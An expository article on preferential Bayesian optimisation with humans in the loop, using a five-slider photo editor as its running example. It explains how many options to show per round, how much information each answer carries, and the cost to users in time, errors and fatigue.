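# Choice-set size and diversity in human-in-the-loop preference optimisation

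## What does a preference-based optimiser ask of a person?

Preference-based optimisation is a family of methods for finding what a person wants when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A system shows the person a few candidates, the person picks the best, and the system uses that pick to choose the next few. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone wearing an exoskeleton who walks briefly with each of two gaits and says which was more comfortable. Other systems tune animations, lighting or generated images in the same way. The best-developed branch, preferential Bayesian optimisation, keeps a statistical estimate of the person's preferences and revises it after every answer.

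For example, a photo editor might have five colour settings, each running from 0 to 1: brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature (how warm the colours look) and tint. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023) used such an editor to compare novices with more experienced users in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*. A person editing a dull holiday picture will often recognise the right version on sight without being able to name its five values. Trying every combination is impractical, since even ten positions per setting give 100,000 versions.

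Each version of the photo is an *option*. The versions on screen together form a *choice set*, and their number is the *set size*, K (papers also use q, k, m or n).

### Why comparisons and not scores

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation works from measurements. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe its use in materials research, where one trial can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so each must be chosen carefully. In the photo editor, the scarce measurement is a human judgement, and the obvious way to get one is to ask for a mark out of ten.

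People are poor at giving such marks. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, point out that scales differ between people and drift within one person's session, and that early examples anchor later marks. People find it easier to compare options. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, imagine a user, Alice, who wants a generated picture of the street where she grew up. Even when she can't describe the street any better to the image generator, she can still tell which of several new pictures is closest to her memory, though she would struggle to say by how much.

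In an early experiment, reported in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) compared scoring single animations with choosing between two. They showed users a target animation of smoke and asked them to find the four parameter values behind it. Users who scored one animation at a time needed 28.35 rounds on average, and users who chose between two needed 8.45. Those who chose between two also saw fewer different animations (14.44 against 28.35), even though each round showed them a pair.

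But the pairs did not bring users closer to the target. Their average error was 0.36, against 0.31 with scores, and with 20 sessions of each kind and standard deviations around 0.3, that difference means little. Besides asking a different question, the screen with pairs always included the system's current best guess, which the single-animation screen did not, and this may have helped users finish sooner. So the experiment supports using comparisons to save effort, but it doesn't settle whether they give a better result.

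### The loop

A session with the photo editor runs as follows.

1. **Show a choice set.** At first there are no answers to go on, so the system scatters its options over the range of settings. Ou and colleagues spent the first four rounds this way, with four versions of the photo in each.
2. **Record the answer.** The simplest kind is *winner feedback*: the person clicks the best of the K options and gives no opinion on the rest. Ou and colleagues asked for more, a ranking of all four, and added an "I don't know" box for versions that a person could not place.
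3. **Update the surrogate model.** This is the system's running estimate of how much the person would like every possible version of the photo, including the many that have never been on screen.
4. **Apply the acquisition rule.** The rule is a formula that rates possible options, or whole choice sets, by how useful it would be to ask about them. The highest-rated set comes next.
5. **Repeat.** Steps 1 to 4 make one *round*. In Ou and colleagues' study people could stop once they were satisfied, and the task ended after 20 rounds in any case. Rajagopalan and colleagues work with a typical budget of 50 questions.
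6. **Recommend.** The system returns the version with the highest estimated utility. It need not be one that the person has seen.

Every round adds to the person's *burden*, which is the time, effort and fatigue involved in answering. A method that needs fewer rounds reduces the burden only if the rounds do not become much harder.

### Latent utility and the choice model

To learn from a click, the system needs an assumption about what produces clicks. The usual one is that the person gives every option x a score f(x), the *latent utility*. "Latent" means that nobody observes it, the person included. A *choice model* then turns utilities into the probability of each possible answer. The most common is the softmax, or logistic, model, which Astudillo and colleagues write for a choice set of any size:

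P(pick i) = exp(f_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(f_j/λ)

Here f_i is the utility of option i, the sum runs over all K options in the set, and λ is the noise level. As λ approaches zero, the person always picks the option with the highest utility, and as λ grows, their choices approach a random draw.

Suppose three versions of the photo have utilities 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and λ is 0.5. Dividing by λ gives 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The best version therefore wins with probability 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Other noise levels change the picture a good deal:

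| Version | Utility | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 99.3% | 67% | 42% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7% | 24% | 33% |
| C | 0 | under 0.1% | 9% | 25% |

Only differences in utility matter in this formula. Adding ten to all three utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so a click doesn't show whether the set as a whole is good or bad. With only A and B in the set and λ at 0.5, A wins 73% of the time. Adding C lowers that to 67%, even though C is the worst of the three, because each added option is another that the person might choose by mistake. The odds of A over B stay at 2.72 to 1 whatever other options are shown.

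An older alternative, the probit model, adds normally distributed noise to each option's utility and assumes the person picks the option with the highest total. With two options, the person picks the first with probability Φ((f_1 − f_2)/(√2σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. For pairs, the probit model is called the Thurstone–Mosteller model and the logistic model is called the Bradley–Terry model.

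Both are simplifications, and people depart from them in known ways. Ou and colleagues distinguish a preference, which is a state of mind, from a choice, which is an act that outside influences can distort. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A, because comparing A with C brings up a consideration that had not mattered before. People also change their minds about the goal partway through a session, while the standard method assumes a fixed utility. Some departures are easy to add to the model. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) adds a just-noticeable difference to the probit model, a threshold that lets it represent indifference between two options.

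### Estimating the options nobody has seen

Twenty clicks cannot cover 100,000 versions of a photo, so the surrogate model has to generalise from each version it learns about to similar ones. Most systems use a *Gaussian process* for this. For every setting of the five sliders, it estimates the utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. It treats the utilities of nearby settings as correlated, so evidence about one photo also counts, more weakly, for similar photos.

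A formula called the kernel sets how strongly two options are correlated. In its most common form, two options at distance d have a correlation of exp(−d²/2θ²), where θ is a width that someone has to choose or estimate. With θ at 0.2, two photos that differ only in brightness, by 0.1, have a correlation of 0.88. If they differ by 0.6, the correlation is 0.01, so learning about one gives almost no information about the other.

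The tutorial by Brochu and colleagues gives a toy example with a single setting and five answers: 0.2 beats 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6; 0.35 beats 0.5; and 0.8 beats 0.7. The Gaussian process infers a whole utility curve from these answers. No answer links 0.7 or 0.8 to the other points, so their estimated utility relative to 0.2 depends entirely on the assumption that utility changes smoothly.

That assumption matters a great deal when users give few answers. In the smoke study, users choosing between pairs took 12.43 rounds on average when an expert set the kernel's parameters by hand. The average fell to the 8.45 rounds given above when Brochu and colleagues instead estimated the parameters from earlier users' sessions. This is a larger gain than many refinements of the acquisition rule could be expected to bring.

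The calculations have no exact solution because a click is not a measurement with normally distributed error, so systems use approximations. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct options. This hardly matters after a few dozen clicks, but it matters more when fine-tuning language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) judges Gaussian processes less suitable for that task because they scale poorly with both the number of observations and the number of dimensions.

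### Exploitation, exploration and regret

The acquisition rule can select a version of the photo because its estimated utility is high (*exploitation*) or because its utility is uncertain and showing it would help to find out (*exploration*). A system that only exploits may refine a mediocre warm-toned photo for twenty rounds and never try a cool one, while a system that only explores keeps producing odd versions long after the person's taste is clear.

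Expected improvement, a classic acquisition rule, combines an option's estimated utility and the uncertainty of that estimate in one number. This number is the average amount by which the option would beat the *incumbent* (the option with the highest estimated utility so far), counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the incumbent's estimate is 0.85. A candidate with an estimate of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of about 0.05. A second candidate has an estimate of only 0.60 but a standard deviation of 0.50. It has about a 31% chance of beating the incumbent, possibly by a lot, and its expected improvement is about 0.10, so the rule selects it over the first.

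Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007) tested this balance on people in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*. Five subjects looked for a target image among 38 rendered materials, two images at a time. One image was always the one with the highest predicted utility, and the study varied how the system chose the new option shown against it, the *challenger*. Subjects needed 8.56 clicks on average when the system used expected improvement, and 17.87 when it chose the most uncertain image, hardly better than the 18.40 for a randomised spread of images. Each average is over 50 trials. Five people is a small sample, but the gap is wide. The paper plausibly suggests that the most uncertain images do worse because they tend to sit in the corners of the parameter space, where they reveal little about the rest.

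If two versions of the photo are equally good, the person will split their clicks between them however often the question comes up. A rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer would keep choosing that pair. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) therefore directs exploration at uncertainty about the probability of each answer. This uncertainty shrinks as answers come in.

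Success is usually measured by *regret*, the utility of the best possible option minus the utility of the one the system recommends. If the best version of the photo is worth 1.0 and the recommended one 0.8, regret is 0.2. This measure leaves out the quality of the other versions shown along the way and how tired the user gets. Computing regret requires the true utilities, which are known in a simulation but not for a real person. Studies with people therefore use substitutes, such as the number of clicks needed to reach a known target or the distance from it, so their results cannot be compared directly with the regret curves from simulations.

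### Where the method came from

Statistical models of choice go back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) combined the probit model of pairwise choices with a Gaussian process over latent utilities. Their method learned from comparisons already collected, and they left actively choosing which questions to ask to future work. *LILO* (2025) uses a language model to turn a person's written comments into pairwise preferences, but still fits this kind of model to them.

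In 2007, Brochu and colleagues used the user's previous answers to choose each new question. They argued that a system for finding the best option only needs to learn the utility function near its peak, and that modelling the rest wastes the user's answers. In simulations with two settings, expected improvement had a lower average error after 20 questions than the uncertainty-seeking rule had after 50. With six settings, neither rule came close to the optimum within 50 questions, and the researchers thought that asking a real user more than 50 would be unacceptable. When the group moved on to smoke animation in 2010, users found pairs inefficient and said they would rather pick from a larger gallery. The new interface showed four animations at once.

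González and colleagues gave the field its name in 2017. They objected that the earlier rule selected questions greedily and could exploit too much. They instead placed the Gaussian process over pairs of options, which they called duels, and searched for the option with the highest chance, on average, of beating another option. Astudillo and colleagues point out that averaging over the whole range of settings makes this method intractable even for problems of moderate dimension. *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues, 2020) extended the framework from pairs to groups of two or more options.

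Once a system can learn from a choice set of any size, its designer has to decide how many options to show in each round and which ones. The photo editor could show two versions or twelve, and they could be small variations on the incumbent or photos that have nothing in common. The designer has to make these two decisions together, because twelve nearly identical photos take longer to look through than two, and a choice among them is close to random.

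## How much does one answer reveal as more options are shown?

The information in an answer is usually measured in *bits*. One bit settles a question with two equally likely outcomes, such as a fair coin toss, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes an answer can distinguish. With winner feedback, an answer names one of K options, so it reveals at most log₂ K bits: 1 for a pair, 2 for four options, 2.58 for six and 3.32 for ten.

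A click reaches that ceiling only if all K options are equally likely to win. When the chances are unequal, the ceiling is the *entropy* of the answer, which is the average of −log₂ p over the possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability p. Suppose the photo editor shows the incumbent with three challengers, and the incumbent has an estimated 85% chance of winning and each challenger 5%. The entropy is then 0.85 bits, so a click on this set of four can reveal less than a click on an evenly matched pair, which can reveal 1 bit.

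The maximum information per answer, log2 K bits for K options, also sets a minimum session length. Identifying one photo among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits. Even with perfect answers to perfectly chosen questions, that requires at least 17 pairs (34 photos viewed), nine sets of four (36 photos) or five sets of ten (50 photos). Larger sets need fewer rounds, but sets of more than four yield less information per option shown than pairs do: the values are 0.50, 0.53, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33 bits per option for K = 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The peak at three is too slight to matter much.

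### Richer answers

The person could rank the whole set or tick every photo they like, instead of clicking just one. K options have K! possible orders (K × (K−1) × … × 1), so a full ranking carries up to log₂(K!) bits. Ticking one or more options allows 2^K − 1 different answers.

| K | Name the winner | Tick one or more | Rank all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.81 | 2.58 |
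| 4 | 2.00 | 3.91 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 5.98 | 9.49 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 10.00 | 21.79 |

Ranking four photos can reveal as much as picking the best of 24, because each question has 24 possible answers. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared ranking with picking the best option over 25 questions in simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks. Ranking three options taught the system as much as picking the best of five. This roughly matches the maximum information each answer can carry, which is 2.58 bits for the ranking and 2.32 bits for the pick.

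Ticks, which let a person choose several options, are harder to interpret. In *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti (2021) model a person who picks, for example, three options out of five. They assume that the person prefers at least one of the chosen options to each rejected one, but the answer doesn't reveal which. Several options can be chosen together because the person has several criteria. For example, one photo may have the best skin tones and another the best sky. With a single latent utility there are no such trade-offs, and the model reduces to winner feedback. A designer who wants ticks to reveal more about a single utility has to decide what a tick means, such as "among my top three" or "good enough".

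A plain click can also seem more informative than it is. Clicking A in a set of four implies that A beats B, C and D. Three separate comparisons could carry 3 bits, but the click carries only 2 because these three facts overlap. If the system knows nothing beforehand, A has a 1/2 chance of beating B. An option that has beaten B is probably good, so its chance of beating C is 2/3, and if it beats C too, its chance of beating D is 3/4. The three facts therefore carry 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits. In a set of ten, the ninth fact adds only 0.15 bits.

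Systems often split answers into pairs because pairs are easier to compute with. Siivola and colleagues tried an approximation that does this for clicks and ignores the overlap between pairs. In their worked example, it left the system more certain than a slower, more accurate calculation did, though approximations of this type tend to be overconfident for other reasons too. For full rankings, the evidence is mixed. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) got better results and faster computation by splitting rankings into pairs. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model supplies the rankings, keeping each ranking whole seemed to work better once it contained more candidates, but the sample was small.

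### What mistakes take away

People sometimes miss the best option. Suppose that every option is equally likely to be the best, that the person misses it with probability e, and that the misses fall evenly on the other K−1 options. The answer then carries

log₂ K − H(e) − e·log₂(K−1) bits,

where H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1−e)·log₂(1−e). The first term is the ceiling. H(e) is the cost of not knowing whether this particular click was a mistake. The last term is the cost of not knowing, if it was a mistake, which of the other options was really the best.

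A pick from four options with a 10% error rate reveals 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. A pick from ten options with a 40% error rate reveals less, at 3.32 − 0.97 − 1.27 = 1.08 bits.

| K | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 1.88 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.54 | 1.97 | 1.08 |

At any given error rate, an answer is more informative when the set is larger, so whether a larger set helps depends on how fast errors grow with the number of options, K. If a person misses the best of four options 10% of the time, an answer from a set of ten is more informative as long as they miss the best option less than about 33% of the time.

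Spreading the misses evenly is a pessimistic assumption. Suppose instead that the ten photos form five pairs of near-twins and that every wrong answer picks the best photo's twin. With the same 40% error rate, the answer now carries 2.35 bits, of which 2.32 identify the right pair and only 0.03 identify the better twin. Picking the wrong twin causes little regret because the two are nearly equally good, but including a second photo in each pair adds almost nothing to what the system learns.

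### Do larger sets reduce the number of answers?

The number of answers a whole search needs depends on more than the information in one answer. Saha and Gopalan (2018) studied a simple case in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*. There are n options, the system shows K of them in each round, and the person picks a winner according to the softmax model, known in this literature as the Plackett–Luce model. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the system must return an option that is nearly the best, meaning it would beat the true best more than 1/2 − ε of the time.

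They proved that in the worst case every method needs a number of answers of the order of

(n/ε²)·ln(1/δ).

This bound is the same as for pairs and does not depend on the set size K. The paper also presents methods that come within a logarithmic factor of it. So with winner feedback, larger sets do not speed up the search by any factor that grows with K.

One of these methods, Trace-the-Best, shows why. It presents the running winner with K−1 new options and repeats the set (2K/ε²)·ln(2n/δ) times. It keeps the running winner unless another option has clearly beaten it, then moves on to the next K−1. With larger sets, there are fewer to show, but each needs more repetitions because every option in it wins less often. For example, with ε = 0.1, a best option might win 60% of the clicks when paired with any other, where chance would give it 50%. Among ten options it would win 14%, where chance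 would give it 10%, and that smaller difference is harder to detect.

The error formula applies exactly here because the losing options are tied and share the remaining clicks evenly. It gives 0.029 bits for the pair and 0.013 for the set of ten, so the information falls by more than half even though the ceiling more than triples. The set of ten covers five times as many options, which slightly more than makes up for the loss.

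With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, Trace-the-Best needs about 328,000 answers when options are shown in pairs and 182,000 when they are shown in sets of ten. Nobody will answer that many questions, so the theorem describes how the number of answers scales, not how many a photo session would need. Although the two counts are of the same order, pairs need 1.8 times as many answers as sets of ten, a difference that would matter to a tired user. The saving with this method never exceeds a factor of two, however large K becomes.

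These figures describe the worst case, in which all the options are close contenders. A follow-up paper, *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019), presents a method for which the number of answers needed depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose each option has the weight exp(f/λ), rescaled so that the best has weight 1, and S is the sum of the K largest weights. The number of answers needed is then proportional to S/K, apart from logarithmic factors.

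Suppose the best option has weight 1 and all the others 0.01, which puts their utility 4.6λ lower. S/K is then 0.505 for pairs and 0.109 for sets of ten, so pairs need about 4.6 times as many answers. If the others have weight 0.99 instead, S/K is 0.995 for pairs and 0.991 for sets of ten, so the larger sets have almost no advantage. Large sets are therefore more useful for discarding clearly worse options than for separating close ones. A photo session tends to begin with discarding and end with close comparisons, which is a reason to show more options early than late.

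If the person ranks the top m options in the set instead of picking only a winner, the worst-case number of answers needed falls by a factor of m, to the order of (n/(mε²))·ln(1/δ). Saha and Gopalan explain that such a ranking carries about m times as many bits as a single winner. In the follow-up's simulations, doubling m roughly halved the number of answers. However, ranking five photos takes more work than clicking one, so the person's total effort falls by less than the number of answers does.

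### What the result assumes

The proof relies on the softmax model, in which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on screen. The methods use this property to turn each click into pairwise win counts that remain valid across sets. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) extends the result to models that add independent noise of other shapes to each utility, including the probit model. The number of answers needed then also depends on a constant determined by the shape of the noise and unaffected by K. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports that, with winner feedback, larger sets also bring no gain when the goal is to rank all the options.

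The noise level λ is also the same for every K, so errors increase in larger sets only because there are more competitors, not because the person gets tired or skips some of the photos. This assumption makes large sets look more useful than they would be with real people.

These proofs assume that the options are unrelated, which is the assumption that fits the photo editor least. Under it, learning that a warm photo is good gives no information about a slightly warmer one, so the system has to test all n options separately. The bound is enormous for 100,000 versions of a photo, but it is irrelevant to the editor because a Gaussian process uses each answer to revise its estimates for all similar versions. Saha and Gopalan list preferences based on an option's features among the problems they leave open.

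Lee and colleagues describe each option by d features and assume that utility is a weighted sum of them, so an answer about one option informs the estimates for all the others. Their method builds each set greedily, starting from the pair with the greatest uncertainty and adding options as long as the average uncertainty in the set does not fall. After T rounds with K options each, its regret is at most of the order of d/√(TK), which does not depend on the total number of options available. To guarantee a given regret, sets of ten need about a fifth as many rounds as pairs. Earlier guarantees worsened by factors of K² or K³ as K grew, which Lee and colleagues considered counterintuitive because a longer ranking contains more information.

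But the person in that model ranks the entire set. The battling-bandits result already predicts a gain proportional to K for full rankings of unrelated options, so this gain is weak evidence about single clicks.

Siivola and colleagues ran simulations closer to the photo editor's case, combining a Gaussian process with sets of four options. Across six test functions, using a full ranking instead of only the winner made less difference than changing the acquisition rule. In theory, a full ranking has a fourfold advantage when the options are unrelated. One plausible reason for the smaller effect in the simulations is that the lower part of a ranking describes regions the search is about to leave.

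None of the theorems covers winner feedback with related options, the case that Siivola and colleagues simulated. The bound is flat because close contenders split the clicks between them, and similar photos would do the same, so enlarging a set of near-copies should gain nothing. A set spread across the range of settings is more like the favourable case, with one or two good photos and several obvious losers. A click in such a set also counts against everything that resembles the losers. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger sets to help somewhat early in a search, but simulations and studies with people are needed to measure how much.

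### Moving a slider

*Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *projective query*, another way to get more from one answer without putting more photos on screen. The system fixes a starting point x and a direction ξ, and the person moves a slider along the line x + αξ to the position they like best. In the photo editor, the system might hold brightness, contrast, saturation and tint fixed while the person adjusts temperature. Because the person prefers the chosen position α to every other position on the line, Mikkola and colleagues describe the answer as equivalent to infinitely many pairwise comparisons.

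A slider answer implies infinitely many comparisons, but it carries finite information because those comparisons overlap even more than the pairwise facts behind a click. If the person can tell apart 20 positions on the slider, the answer carries at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, slightly less than a ranking of four photos. The model also limits how much one answer counts. For each other position β, it computes the probit probability that β would beat the chosen position α. It averages this probability over the slider, whose length it scales to 1, and uses exp(−average) as the likelihood of the answer. Because the average lies between 0 and 1, one answer can favour one utility curve over another by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

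Mikkola and colleagues compared sliders with pairs on four test functions with 2, 6, 10 and 20 settings, allowing 100 queries each. Every slider method beat every pairwise method, even the slider method that chose its lines at random. Pairs are at a disadvantage in such spaces because one comparison covers very little. Five settings with ten positions each allow ten billion ordered pairs of photos. But part of the gap probably comes from the pairwise approach used, that of González and colleagues, which is hard to compute beyond a few settings. The simulated user also found the best point on each slider almost perfectly, and the comparison counted a whole slider adjustment as one query, the same as one choice between a pair.

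It is also unclear how much of the continuum matters. An earlier slider method, by Koyama and colleagues (2017), recorded each answer as just two pairwise comparisons. According to Mikkola and colleagues, Koyama's team tried including more points along the slider and saw no significant improvement.

In a small test with people, two materials scientists, one non-expert and a bot giving random answers positioned a camphor molecule on a copper surface, adjusting one of six coordinates at a time over 24 queries. The program then let each final position settle into the nearest stable arrangement and computed its energy, where lower is better. The experts' four sessions ended between −1.01 and −1.03 electronvolts, the non-expert's two near −0.77, and the bot's four between −0.64 and −0.96. The sliders captured the experts' knowledge, but both experts already knew the solution, so the test was more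 about recording knowledge than searching. The molecule's height above the surface seemed to be the hardest coordinate to judge by eye.

A slider can change several settings at once, for example by making a photo warmer, darker and less saturated. In simulations, these mixed sliders gave the best results on the function with 20 settings, while sliders that changed one setting at a time did best on the other three functions. Mikkola and colleagues expect mixed sliders to be harder for people to use, and used only single-setting sliders in the molecule test.

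## What does comparing more options cost a person?

The calculations so far treat every round as equally demanding, whether the set holds two photos or ten. But a larger set takes longer to look through and may lead to more mistakes. Over a session, the effort can become tiring, and some people give up or end up less happy with what they chose. A designer has to consider these problems separately, because a change that reduces one can make another worse. For example, showing more photos in fewer rounds may save a tired user some clicks but make each click less reliable.

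Most of the evidence comes from outside preference-based optimisation, chiefly from consumer psychology and from surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical goods.

### Time per round

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) reports how long experts took to compare pairs of options in five pilot studies at Meta. Each option was a list of four to nine measured outcomes, like those a company gets from testing a new version of its product on some of its users. The experts, who were data scientists and machine-learning engineers, took between 7.8 and 12.7 seconds per comparison on average. Lin and colleagues therefore estimated that 75 comparisons would take about 15 minutes, which they considered cautious.

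Individual answer times varied a lot, with standard deviations between 3.0 and 8.1 seconds. The amount of material on screen does not explain the differences between pilots. A pilot with nine outcomes per option had the fastest average, while the pilot with four averaged 8.6 seconds. Two pilots with the same number of settings and outcomes averaged 8.8 and 12.7 seconds.

One likely reason is that people ignore most of the attributes they are shown. Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, showed 30 people cars, houses and basketball players and asked which attributes they had considered when comparing them. The cars had 57 attributes, the houses 33 and the players 104, but for each, more than 80% of participants reported considering five or fewer.

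Lin and colleagues' pilots used only pairs, so they give no information about how time grows with the set size K. A common starting point is Hick's law, named after the psychologist William Hick, who published it in 1952:

T = a + b·log₂(K + 1)

Here T is the response time, a is a fixed time for seeing and moving, and b is the extra time per bit. In Hick's task, a person watched a group of lamps and pressed the key for whichever lamp lit up. In such tasks b is roughly 0.15 seconds per bit, so going from two lamps to ten adds only about 0.3 seconds.

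Response time grows logarithmically with the number of lamps because the person knows what each signal means and can notice the lit lamp without checking them one by one. A similar pattern can hold for an alphabetical menu, where someone who knows the word they want can jump to roughly the right place and narrow down from there.

To choose the best of ten unfamiliar photos, a person has to look at all ten, because nothing marks the best one out in advance. If they compare each new photo with their favourite so far, a set of K photos takes K looks and K − 1 comparisons, so the time grows in proportion to K. If several photos are close, the person will go back and forth between them, and the time can grow faster. Comparing every pair in a set of ten would take 45 comparisons.

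The difference between the two patterns is large. Suppose a pair takes ten seconds and, for simplicity, none of that time is fixed.

| K | Time grows with log₂(K + 1) | Time grows with K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 s | 10 s |
| 4 | 15 s | 20 s |
| 6 | 18 s | 30 s |
| 10 | 22 s | 50 s |

Real photo sessions probably fall between the two columns, nearer the right-hand one. People can dismiss an obviously bad photo at a glance, which saves time early in a search, when sets tend to include some. They can't save time this way when they have to experience the options one after another. Someone wearing an exoskeleton must walk with every gait, so ten gaits take at least five times as long as two, and by the tenth the person also has to remember how the first felt.

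### Mistakes

In Lin and colleagues' pilots, even experts comparing only two options answered wrongly about 10% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, a comparison with that error rate yields 0.53 bits instead of 1.

Evidence on larger sets comes mostly from *discrete-choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products, journeys or policies. Each option is described by a short table of attributes, usually including a price. Economists use the answers to estimate how much people would pay for each attribute. They also estimate the *error variance*, which measures how much of the variation in choices the attributes don't explain. In the softmax model the error variance is proportional to λ², so a higher variance means a higher noise level and less consistent choices.

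Larger sets can cause mistakes by giving the best option more competitors and by making the person less careful. Only the second increases the error variance. Suppose the best photo has a utility of 1 and all the others 0. With λ at 0.5, the best photo wins 71% of the time in a set of four and 45% in a set of ten. If the larger set also makes the person careless, so that λ rises to 0.7, the best photo wins only 32% of the time. The theorems in the previous section leave out the effect of carelessness.

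To measure the second effect, researchers give different people surveys of different sizes and fit a *heteroscedastic logit model*, a softmax model in which λ can vary with the survey's design, such as the number of options per question. They assume that people value the attributes the same way whatever the design, and they explain any change in consistency by a change in λ.

*Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) asked people in Chile to choose between journeys that differed in travel time and cost. The experiment varied the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels and the number of questions. All five affected the error variance. The experiment built on Hensher's earlier *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality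 on Willingness to Pay*, which combined 16 survey designs of different sizes in one study.

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found that error variance, or noise in people's choices, first fell and then rose as they added options, according to a review of earlier research in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* by Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017). Weng and colleagues suggest that a few more options make the choice easier because one of them is more likely to suit the person, until the extra complexity outweighs this benefit. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, identify five options per question and six questions per survey as the best design.

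Other results make it doubtful that five is a general optimum. *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates* (Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues, 2010), a British follow-up to the Chilean study, concluded that complexity may matter less than researchers had expected and that more complex designs do not necessarily give poorer results. The number of options is also only an indirect measure of how hard a choice feels. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* notes that researchers had usually assumed they could infer difficulty from objective measures of complexity, and describes a survey that asked respondents to rate the difficulty of each choice. Difficulty matters because people who find a choice hard may use shortcuts instead of weighing all the information.

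Several of these studies found that the design hardly affected willingness to pay, which might suggest that the extra noise is harmless. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect. In *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context*, Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller (2015) found that accounting for the change in error variance did not significantly alter their estimates. Weng and colleagues asked residents of New South Wales about restoring a large wetland. Each person answered eight questions that offered the current situation plus one, two or three alternatives. The estimated value of a full restoration did not differ significantly between the three versions.

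Willingness to pay is the weight people put on an attribute divided by the weight they put on cost. Extra noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A stable ratio is therefore evidence that people's priorities stay the same on average in larger sets, but not that a single answer is as reliable as in smaller sets. A survey can make up for noisy answers by recruiting more people, while a photo-editing program has one user and perhaps twenty clicks to learn from.

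A more direct test is to set the value of each option in advance, so that researchers know the right answer. Weng and colleagues describe laboratory experiments by Collins and Vossler (2009) that did this, in which people departed from the right answer more often with three options than with two. But these experiments concerned public goods, where participants have a reason to vote tactically. Someone who expects their favourite project to lose may back their second choice instead. The user of a photo editor has no such reason, so the result probably overstates how many mistakes a third photo would cause.

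People also differ in how many options they can handle. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose sets of three, four or six options. About 30% chose six, and those whose earlier choices had been most consistent were the most likely to do so. This is an argument for letting users set K themselves. Self-selection also makes the results easy to misread, since large sets would seem to cause few mistakes partly because careful people had chosen them.

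### Fatigue over many rounds

In *interactive evolutionary computation*, a person rates a screen of candidates, and the system combines and mutates the best-rated ones to produce the next screen, or generation. Researchers in this field encountered user fatigue well before preferential Bayesian optimisation existed. In a 2001 survey, Hideyuki Takagi identified it as the field's main remaining problem. Fatigue typically limited a session to 10 or 20 generations, and screen space limited the number of candidates per generation. With sounds or moving images, which people must take in one after another, the limit was how many they could remember.

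With 12 images per generation, 10 to 20 generations require 120 to 240 ratings. That range reflects what designers had found workable, and rating every candidate is harder than clicking a winner, so the range doesn't translate directly into a number of rounds for a photo editor. One remedy in Takagi's survey was to make each judgement coarser, for example by having people rate on five levels instead of a hundred.

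Survey researchers have looked for fatigue by checking whether answers become noisier towards the end of a questionnaire. The results are less worrying than Takagi's survey would suggest. Hess, Hensher and Daly, in *Not Bored Yet* (2012), found no clear decline in consistency from the early questions to the late ones in several stated-choice surveys. This may be partly because people get better at a task as they repeat it, which can hide the effect of tiredness. However, Chung and colleagues found an optimum of only six questions, which suggests that fatigue does affect answers.

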